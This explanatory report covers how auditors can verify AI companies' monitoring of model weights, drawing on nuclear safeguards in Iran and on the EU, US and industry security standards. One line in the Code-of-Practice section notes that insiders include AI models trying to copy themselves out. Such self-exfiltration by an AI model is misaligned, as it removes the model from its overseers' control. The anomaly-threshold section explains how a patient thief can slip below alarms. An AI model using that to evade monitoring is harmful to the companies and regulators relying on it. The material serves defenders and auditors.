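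The operator could respond by taking 80 grams from every container. Inspectors could then discover the theft by measuring any three containers, but only if their instrument can detect a 4 percent shortfall. They therefore combine quick tests on many containers with precise measurements on a few.

### Seals, cameras and sensors

Inspectors can't remeasure everything on each visit, so they need evidence that what they measured last time is still there and unchanged. They call this continuity of knowledge. It depends largely on equipment that the agency controls, unlike a clinic's temperature logger, which belongs to the clinic being checked.

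A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. For example, some reactors run for 18 months without refuelling. In a year when such a reactor stays closed, inspectors don't measure the fuel in its core and instead rely on the seal they applied at the last verification. They check the fuel when the reactor next opens. If a seal is broken, the old measurement no longer counts and somebody has to measure again. The break doesn't prove theft, since a maintenance worker may have cut the seal by accident.

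Cameras cover places where material has to move. The interval between pictures should be shorter than the time needed to remove an item, so that a removal can't happen entirely between two frames. Unattended sensors record radiation, flow or, in some enrichment plants, the enrichment level of gas in a pipe. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

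Many instruments also send state-of-health signals, which serve the same purpose as the badge reader's once-a-minute signal in the server room example. They report whether the device has power, how much storage remains and whether anyone has opened its housing, so the agency can send a technician before a gap in the record grows. Inspectors still have to look at the pictures, because a camera can work normally while a box blocks its lens. The agency also needs the government's permission to transmit data from the site. Without it, inspectors may not discover a fault until their next visit.

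### How often to inspect, and with how much warning

Inspection frequency depends on two goals. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude, for each balance period, that nobody diverted a significant quantity. The timeliness goal is to detect a sudden diversion within a time limit based on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
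|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency's traditional timeliness goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. A plant with fresh plutonium may therefore need a full stocktaking once a year and smaller checks every month. The monthly goal is something of a compromise, because a country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could turn it into finished parts before the next one.

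Predictable visits also give the operator time to prepare. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week for other plants, though inspectors may make some routine visits without notice. Suppose an operator has to remove material for ten working days to use it secretly, but can put it back overnight. Visits with a day's notice would never catch this. Twelve unannounced visits on random dates in a year of 250 working days would have about a 39 percent chance of catching it.

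At some fuel plants the agency combines random visits with "mailbox declarations". The operator sends figures for receipts, stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, without knowing whether an inspector will come. If one does, she checks the plant against figures the operator can no longer change. An AI company could similarly deposit a daily summary of its logs with the auditor.

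### How the record broke in Iran

In a 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union, Iran accepted much closer monitoring than usual, which extended to the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later and stopped implementing them altogether on February 23, 2021. A temporary arrangement let the agency's cameras keep running, but Iran held the recordings.

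The arrangement was meant to last only a short time, until the agreement was revived. As Iran repeatedly extended it, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the governing board that he was becoming less confident that the agency could maintain continuity of knowledge, according to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts. Iran had not responded to requests for access to the monitoring equipment. The extensions then became "a significant challenge" to restoring the record, as did Iran's refusal to allow access to a workshop at Karaj, Crisis Group reported.

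In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency therefore lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" it.

Ordinary inspections of Iran's enriched uranium continued until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on the day of the first attack. At 60 percent enrichment, this stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.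 According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had verified 432.9 kg of the stock and estimated the rest. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg in the four weeks before the attack.

News reports still cite that figure, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that it describes a past stock, not what Iran has now. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where some of the material had been stored, but the images don't show what was inside the vehicles. The agency also did not know the precise location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the attacks. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that satellite monitoring was no substitute for access on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections*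 (2026).

Iran argued in February that continued threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Later that month, the United States and Israel attacked again. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in September that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out (UK government, 2026). On September 9, the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, Reuters, 2026).

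By November inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but none of Iran's other declared sites, where they had once worked almost daily. Grossi wrote in a November 13 report, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This inability to verify is not evidence of diversion. On November 18 Grossi again called for gradual steps towards inspections, but Iran maintained that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

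### Why later access does not restore the missing period

If inspectors return to Iran, they can establish a new starting point by counting and measuring what they find. How much they could learn about the period they missed depends on what they knew before it began.

Inspectors have a good earlier figure for Iran's enriched uranium. Finding about 440 kg enriched to 60 percent would be fairly strong evidence that most of it had stayed in the declared stock. It would not show where the uranium had been in the meantime, or rule out that someone had replaced missing material with uranium from a secret plant. If inspectors found only 400 kg, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble, lost in the bombing or hidden elsewhere.

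Centrifuges are harder to account for because nobody outside Iran has monitored how many it has made since February 2021. Inspectors could count every machine Iran showed them and still not know how many it had kept back. This is probably why the agency said the loss for uranium in 2025 "urgently needs to be addressed", but described the loss for centrifuges as permanent.

While the cameras were running, Iran withheld the recordings but could in principle have handed them over for the agency to check for tampering. After Iran removed the cameras, there were no new recordings to hand over. An auditor who finds a gap in a company's log should therefore ask early on whether the entries are late or were never recorded. Late entries may close the gap if she can show that nobody altered them. If logging was off, she needs other evidence from the same hours, such as network records held by another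 firm, because inspecting the server later can't replace it.

### How far the nuclear comparison works for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a more detailed case. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development could be about as manageable as checking nuclear arms agreements has been, mainly because such development relies on thousands of specialised chips. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis disagreed in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published by the think tank Chatham House.

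The comparison with nuclear material is strongest for chips. They are physical objects with serial numbers, so an auditor's count should match the company's records exactly. If a company has received 10,000 chips and scrapped 140, the auditor should find 9,860. If she finds 9,858, measurement error can't explain the difference, and the company has to account for the two missing chips. She can seal racks, put cameras at the loading dock and arrive on a random date. Even a full count would not show what the chips had been doing. To determine that, she would have to reconcile their processing time with its recorded uses.

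A material balance cannot detect the copying of model weights, because copying takes nothing out of the store. An auditor could find every authorised copy in place and unaltered while a thief ran another copy abroad. Nuclear inspectors can also swab for microscopic particles that nuclear work may leave behind, but copying a file need not leave any trace on the original. The auditor therefore has to monitor the routes by which a copy could leave, and a gap in that monitoring is closer to the centrifuge case than to the uranium case.

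The timeliness goal for model weights also has to be much shorter. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second network link, and a thief with suitable chips could use them without months of conversion. Monthly visits might be enough to check a chip inventory, but stopping such a transfer would require automatic monitoring with a very fast response.

IAEA inspectors work under binding agreements with governments, while an AI auditor may have only the access that a company grants by contract. This is a serious weakness, although Iran's case shows that even a treaty does not guarantee access. In either system, inspectors who are denied access can refuse to give a clean conclusion and explain why.

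Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which is close to the standard that nuclear inspectors aim for. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best existing audits reached only the first. Nuclear methods are therefore most useful now for counting chips, securing equipment and making surprise visits, but claims about weights need different evidence.

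## Which rules and standards the auditor can test against

An auditor of AI security has to put together criteria from laws, voluntary codes and technical standards, most of which deal with model weights only briefly or not at all. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work to quantities and time limits fixed in advance.

Auditors measure against benchmarks called criteria. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion is reliable if different auditors applying it to the same facts would reach much the same conclusion. "Adequate security" is too vague by itself to be reliable in this sense, unlike "an analyst opens every alert within 15 minutes". Most legal rules on AI security are closer to "adequate security", so auditors usually have to get the detail from technical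 standards and the company's own policies.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and must track, document and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2, 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). An auditor needs each model's release date to know which deadline applies.

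On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. Its AI Office can demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's preferred first step.

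The Act's most explicit rule on logging, Article 12, is not yet in force. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even in force, Article 12 would be of limited help, because it concerns what a system does in use rather than who copied its weights.

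The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that is probably wrong, since *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had already received them. According to Mondaq, some of the requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so it is useful for an auditor to compare their replies with the logs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic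 about safety incidents.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. An auditor can still test Meta against Article 55, but cannot treat the Code as something Meta promised to follow.

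Signatories must set a Security Goal that names the attackers their security should stop. In the final text, which Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces unofficially, the goal must cover insiders and also outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out. For unreleased weights, the Code's security measures include:

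- a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- a check, at least every six months, of which people and software may use the weights
- intrusion detection on all networks and devices, with a security team that monitors the alerts and responds.

The registry is probably the most useful of these to an auditor because it gives them a list to check the logs' coverage against. The Code is less helpful on the logs themselves because it sets no retention period for access logs, no maximum gap and no deadline for answering an alert. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the change in a report to the AI Office. They need independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the company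 to judge its own expertise. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

The rules for reporting incidents are more exact. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Such breaches include the exfiltration of weights, which the Code defines as covering unauthorised access as well as transfer. Because the five days start when the signatory becomes aware of the breach, a signatory that leaves alerts unread for a month can meet the deadline despite having failed to monitor its weights. An auditor can check for this by comparing the date of the first alert with the date the signatory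 says it became aware.

One EU rule can cause a gap in a log. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation. The Commission may also require the company to disable any logging that could record this access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. An auditor who hears this explanation for a gap should ask for the Commission's instruction and check that the company disabled only the logging it had to.

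### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it trains models with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer works to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

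SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. A company could describe a weak practice, follow it and still comply. But because the law uses the words "implement" and "comply with", an auditor can test whether the company does what its framework says. If the framework requires a daily review of access logs and nobody reviewed them for three weeks, the company has broken its framework and probably the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

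SB 53 does not require the company to prove that its controls work. The company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not have to hire an outside auditor. If nobody investigates, the company's claim to follow its published framework may go untested for years.

California's incident reporting rules are also narrower than the EU Code's. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights or their theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas a signatory of the EU Code must report a theft within five days even if nobody is hurt. An auditor therefore can't take the absence of a report to the state as evidence that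 no theft occurred.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so an audit covering 2026 cannot use it as a criterion.

### Export licences, federal contracts and company frameworks

US export controls matter mainly for data centres abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a January 2025 rule that would have set security conditions on AI chip exports to much of the world. It can still attach conditions to individual licences. In November 2025, for example, it approved chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. An auditor of a site covered by such a licence needs to see the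 licence itself, because the conditions may differ between companies.

Federal contracts can impose conditions too. Cloud services for US civilian agencies generally need approval under the FedRAMP programme, which has traditionally involved an independent assessor. This approval covers the service sold to the government and may well not cover the cluster where the company trains its next model. In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, but such a framework binds a company only through its contracts.

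Companies' own frameworks sometimes go further than the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists independent security audits among its safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans expected to include a sample-based audit of whether controls operated effectively. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels.

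*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared public documents like these with the third draft of the EU Code, measure by measure. Such a comparison shows what a company has promised, but an auditor still has to find out whether the company kept those promises.

A company can also rewrite its framework. If it promises continuous monitoring in January and removes the promise in June, the auditor should test January to June against the old text and the rest of the year against the new one. SB 53 makes this easier because it requires large developers to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

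### NIST's controls and their blanks

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, has the most detailed criteria for logs. Federal agencies must use it, and private companies may adopt it. NIST finalised a revision in 2025 (Biometric Update, *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security*), so an auditor should note which release the company follows.

The catalogue groups its controls into 20 families. The audit and accountability family, AU, covers logs, and the incident response family, IR, covers what staff do after an event. System monitoring is a single control, SI-4, in the system and information integrity family. Together, these controls cover all five parts of a company's monitoring claim, but many contain blanks marked "organization-defined".

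| Part of the claim | Relevant NIST control | What the company fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AU-2, event logging | Which events to log |
| Continuity | AU-5, response to logging failures | Who receives an alert, and how soon |
| Accuracy | AU-8, time stamps | How finely the clocks must measure time |
| Integrity | AU-9, protection of logs | Who receives an alert about tampering |
| Response | AU-6, log review, and IR-6, incident reporting | How often to review, what counts as unusual, and how soon staff must report |

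The blanks make the catalogue usable for systems of every kind, but they also mean that an auditor learns little from the claim "we comply with AU-6". A company can satisfy the wording by reviewing its logs once an hour or once a year. FedRAMP fills in many of the blanks and has required a review at least weekly. A weekly review is still far too slow to stop a theft of weights, so the auditor also needs to look at SI-4 and its automated alerts.

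NIST is working on overlays for AI, sets of additions and values that adapt the catalogue to a particular use. One of the five planned overlays is for AI developers, and the project covers model weights. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". At that point the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed a concept paper and an annotated outline for one overlay, on predictive AI. The outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that a company already has the catalogue's moderate baseline in place, a standard selection of controls for systems where a failure would do serious harm. NIST has said that organisations will not have to use the overlays. For now, an auditor can test against the catalogue but not against a finished AI overlay.

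### SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and the Cloud Security Alliance

AI companies are more likely to offer an auditor a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate than an assessment against every NIST control. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the accountants' tests and results. Only a type 2 report can help support a claim about continuous monitoring.

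The SOC 2 criteria require a company to monitor its systems for anomalies, evaluate security events and respond to incidents. The company describes the system to be examined and chooses the controls meant to meet the criteria. It may leave its cloud provider's controls out of the report. The opinion can be favourable even when some tests failed, so the auditor should read the detailed results too.

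A type 2 report can cover much less than a company claims to have monitored. In an invented example, a company's registry lists 14 locations that held model weights throughout 2026, but its report covers only nine of them, from January to September. That is 81 of 168 location-months (9 × 9 out of 14 × 12), or 48 percent. For October to December, the company offers a "bridge letter" in which managers state that nothing important has changed since the report. The letter is only the company's own statement, and it doesn't cover the other five locations.

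An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working management system for information security, with a process for assessing risks and choosing controls. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including logging, monitoring and clock synchronisation. The company may exclude some if it gives reasons in its statement of applicability. Certifiers usually work in three-year cycles with a surveillance audit each year. The certificate contains no test results for individual controls, so it is weaker evidence about a particular log than a good type 2 report.

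ISO 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI. Its control on event logs lets the company decide at which stages of an AI system's life to keep them, as long as they cover the system in use. A company could follow this control without logging access to weights that are still in training.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has criteria closer to the subject. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Thirteen are in a section on model security that covers the protection of weights. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. It lists SOC 2 type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports as possible evidence, but tells auditors to confirm that these reports cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

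The guidance also contains a good test of completeness. For secure development, auditors should obtain a full inventory of the models a company built or changed during the period, then compare it with training job logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. A model that appears in a job log but not in the inventory may also be missing from the monitoring. Other instructions are less precise. Auditors should ensure, for example, that someone reviews logs of requests to the company's software interfaces "regularly", which could mean daily or quarterly. The guidance is voluntary and relies on auditors' professional judgement.

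### The SL5 draft

None of these general standards is designed for a company facing the most capable state attackers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, is writing one for RAND's highest security level. In version 0.1, published in March as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The EU Code requires every signatory to plan for a much smaller outside group, with 10 people and roughly $1 million.

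The draft is an overlay of 43 controls from ten NIST families. It covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, such as building secure facilities, designing security features into chips and vetting staff. It also includes a limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, an isolated part of a data centre where systems with direct access to protected weights run.

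The ten families do not include audit and accountability or incident response. Thiergart and colleagues intend the complete standard to cover both by building on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's security level for cloud systems that hold secret information. Impact Level 6 in turn builds on FedRAMP's high baseline and the rules for national security systems. Until they publish a detailed mapping, an auditor has to take the logging criteria directly from those baselines.

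A few requirements for monitoring appear elsewhere in the draft:

- Staff must log all the activities of escorted visitors in secure zones.
- Companies should account for and monitor the data leaving weight enclaves.
- They must continuously verify attestations, which are signed statements from chips about their identity and the software they started with, and keep the results in a log that reveals tampering.

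The draft fills in some of NIST's blanks. For example, it requires a new background check every 13 months for staff in the most sensitive posts. The company chooses any value the draft leaves open. The draft requires tests of whether data can be smuggled out but does not set their frequency, so a company could test every month or every five years.

The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. For an outside auditor, the certificate is a claim to test, because it comes from the person responsible for the site's security.

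A web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) was updated on June 4, but it still has 43 controls in ten families, and the group still labels it version 0.1. That copy is not on the group's own website, so an auditor should get the current text from the group before citing it. Both editions are too incomplete for a company to claim that it "meets SL5".

### Turning the rules into tests

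An auditor can combine these sources by taking the legal duty from the AI Act or SB 53, the list of subjects from NIST, and the exact values from the company's policies. She should agree on the criteria with the company in writing before she opens the logs, or the company could argue for whichever ones its results satisfy. If a policy allows 30 days to open an alert, she could truthfully report full compliance with a rule that would not stop a theft. Her report therefore has to state the 30-day limit, and she may have to refuse a criterion that is too weak to be meaningful.

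| Criterion | Evidence to require | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: registry of all weight locations | The registry, with dated changes | Search storage systems for unlisted copies |
| EU Code: alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Alert settings, alerts and response records | Copy a harmless test file to an unregistered device |
| EU Code: breach report within five days | First alert, incident file and report | Compare the dates with the AI Office's receipt |
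| SB 53: compliance with the published framework | Every version of the framework, and records of each promised action | Choose promises from the public text and trace them to records |
| NIST AU-5: alerts when logging fails | Settings and past failure alerts | Stop a test logger and time the alert |
| NIST AU-6: regular log review | Dated reviews with findings | Plant a harmless unusual entry and see whether the reviewer reports it |
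| SOC 2 type 2 | The full report, with scope, dates and failed tests | Get it from the accounting firm and compare its scope with the registry |
| ISO 27001 | The certificate and statement of applicability | Confirm the certificate and its scope with the certifier |
| SL5 draft: tamper-evident log of attestations | The log and the chips' signed statements | Verify a sample of signatures independently |

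## Setting limits for access to model weights

Under the rules, the company sets most of its own limits, so an auditor has to judge whether they are sensible before checking whether the company kept to them. Vaccine storage can be checked by temperature, against a range based on the manufacturer's data on heat and cold. Stored model weights have no single equivalent measurement, so the company needs limits on who and what may access the files and on how much data may leave the systems that hold them. Several of these limits are zero, and the limit on outgoing data depends mostly on the size of the weights.

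### Listing every copy

Access limits protect only the copies of the weights they cover, so companies need to inventory every copy first. RAND describes moving all copies onto a small number of monitored, access-controlled systems as a prerequisite for many other controls, and expects it as early as SL2. Lisa Thiergart, then co-leading the SL5 Task Force, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that companies' weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

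A useful inventory lists:

- every finished model, with its fine-tuned and compressed versions
- checkpoints, which are snapshots that a training run saves so that it can resume after a crash
- backups, and copies held by cloud providers or other partners
- the keys that decrypt the weights, and the devices that hold those keys
- every account and system able to read the weights, including backup software and administrators' accounts.

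Checkpoints are easy to overlook, and the last few from a training run may be almost as valuable as the finished model. In a hypothetical example, a 60-day run saves one every six hours, or 240 in total. Company policy is to keep one in ten, so the auditor expects 24 files and 216 logged deletions. Each checkpoint takes up 3 terabytes, because it also holds the data needed to resume training. The 24 files should therefore occupy 72 terabytes, but the storage provider's invoice is for 93. The extra 21 terabytes could hold seven unlisted checkpoints. The explanation may be innocent, since many storage systems keep deleted files for a while so that they can be restored, but those files are still copies of the weights.

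To test whether the company's inventory of weight copies is complete, auditors have to start with records outside it. Invoices, disk purchases, training job logs, backup catalogues and records of large network transfers can point to a copy that nobody registered. A decryption key with no matching file also suggests that a file is missing from the inventory.

The auditor can also have every storage system scanned for known weights by comparing file hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. This finds renamed copies but misses any that have been compressed, encrypted or changed by even a single number, because their hashes are different. So she should also ask for a list of all very large files, and of folders with many medium-sized ones, and have the company explain any she can't identify. A laptop that is switched off during the scan won't appear in the results, so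 she needs to compare the scanned devices with the company's equipment records.

Once a copy of the weights has left the company's systems, searching those systems will not find it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a way to trace such a copy by hiding a code in the model's weights that could record when and where the copy was made. They could still read the code after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

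### Seven things to measure

The limits below are illustrations for a weight enclave that holds a single 1-terabyte model and serves only the company's own staff.

| Quantity | Possible limit | Log source |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound bytes | 1 megabit per second at any moment, and 10 gigabytes in any 30 days | Counter on the network device at the enclave's boundary |
| Reads of weight files | None without a matching job | Storage system's access log |
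| Key releases | One for each approved job | Log of the device that stores the keys |
| Approvals by two people | Two different people before every access, expiring after eight hours | Approval system |
| Changes to the access list | None without an approved request; leavers removed within 24 hours | Account system, checked against personnel records |
| Unsigned code | No program runs without a valid signature | Records of programs run and blocked |
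| Failed attestations | No keys or weights go to a chip that has failed | Service that checks the chips' signed statements |

The auditor should check the total volume of data read as well as the number of reads. If 40 servers each load a one-terabyte model once a week, she expects 40 full reads and 40 terabytes a week. A total of 41 terabytes could mean that someone read an extra copy in small pieces, none of which looked like a full read.

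Logs of decryption key releases provide a second count of how often the stored weights are read. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, calls for companies to encrypt stored weights, keep the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it without the key. If the storage log shows 40 reads and the key log shows 41 releases, one of the logs is wrong or somebody decrypted a copy held elsewhere.

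The auditor should check when each approval was logged as well as who gave it. An approval logged after the access began is a breach, even if both people had the authority to give it. The auditor should also look for one person using two accounts, and for approvers who accept hundreds of requests within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights to be a specially vetted custodian, and suggest enforcing the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two. NIST's guidance on two-person approval suggests rotating who serves as approver, which makes collusion harder.

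Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's partial solution is to let more people use the weights through restricted software that prevents copying. Auditors should therefore count the people who can run the model separately from those who can read its files. The EU Code's check of the access list every six months is a weak limit by itself, because an employee who left the day after one check could keep access until the next.

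A signature on a program shows that someone approved it, but the program may still be harmful. Thiergart and colleagues warn of attacks that combine several individually approved operations to extract data, and they say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They would also ban interactive coding (typing commands and running them immediately) inside weight enclaves, because all code must first be tested and signed.

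The number of failed attestations won't always be zero, because a routine software update can make a healthy chip fail until someone adds the new version to the approved list. The company can promise that a chip that fails attestation receives no keys or weights until staff have found the cause. The auditor can check this by comparing the time of each failure with the key log.

### Fixed limits and learned limits

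The company sets a fixed limit in advance. It can also use software that learns what is normal from past behaviour and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Learned limits can catch activity that fixed rules may miss, such as when an engineer who reads the weights every weekday from the same machine reads them from another at 03:00 on a Sunday.

Such limits work less well on traffic that varies a lot. Suppose servers answering customers' requests send out 400 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 60, and the software raises an alarm at three standard deviations above average, or 580 gigabytes. If the variation follows a bell curve and each day is independent, a false alarm occurs about once every two years. A thief who adds 100 gigabytes a day needs ten days to take 1 terabyte and has a 62 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. At 50 gigabytes a day, the theft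 takes 20 days, but the chance of an alarm falls to 26 percent. Brown and colleagues write that servers running a model do one predictable job, which makes simple checks on outgoing data possible, but that their workload varies so much that an attack could hide in the normal fluctuations.

A patient thief can also raise a limit learned from past activity. If the software recalculates the average every month, the stolen 50 gigabytes a day soon count as normal. If an intruder was already there when the software began learning, it counted the intruder's activity as normal from the start.

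Fixed limits are easier to audit because anyone can compare a reading with a number recorded in advance. With a learned limit, the auditor needs to know what the limit was on each day. Many companies may not keep that history, and without it, a company that has only learned limits can't show which of last year's readings were out of range. It is probably best to use fixed limits as the audit criteria and learned limits as an extra alarm.

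### The cap on data leaving a weight enclave

The SL5 draft's most distinctive limit is built into hardware. Thiergart and colleagues call for a device at the enclave's boundary that can't send data out faster than a fixed rate. The limit should hold even if an attacker controls the computers inside and sets off no alarm. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

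The draft leaves companies to choose a rate that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect. It lists specific thresholds as an open question. An auditor therefore has to check the company's calculation as well as the device's setting.

The cap rests on the assumption that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. The draft requires other controls where this assumption is false, as it probably is for a popular public chatbot. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. For their assumed 100 million daily users, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the model they consider. One image per user per day would bring the total to about 150 terabytes.

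The draft's enclaves serve only a company's internal network, where it is much safer to assume that legitimate output will be small compared with the model weights. If a thousand employees each read ten pages a day, they would need only 30 megabytes of output. AI agents could produce far more. If 10,000 agents each produced 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, their output would total 16 megabits per second and exceed the size of a 1-terabyte model in under six days.

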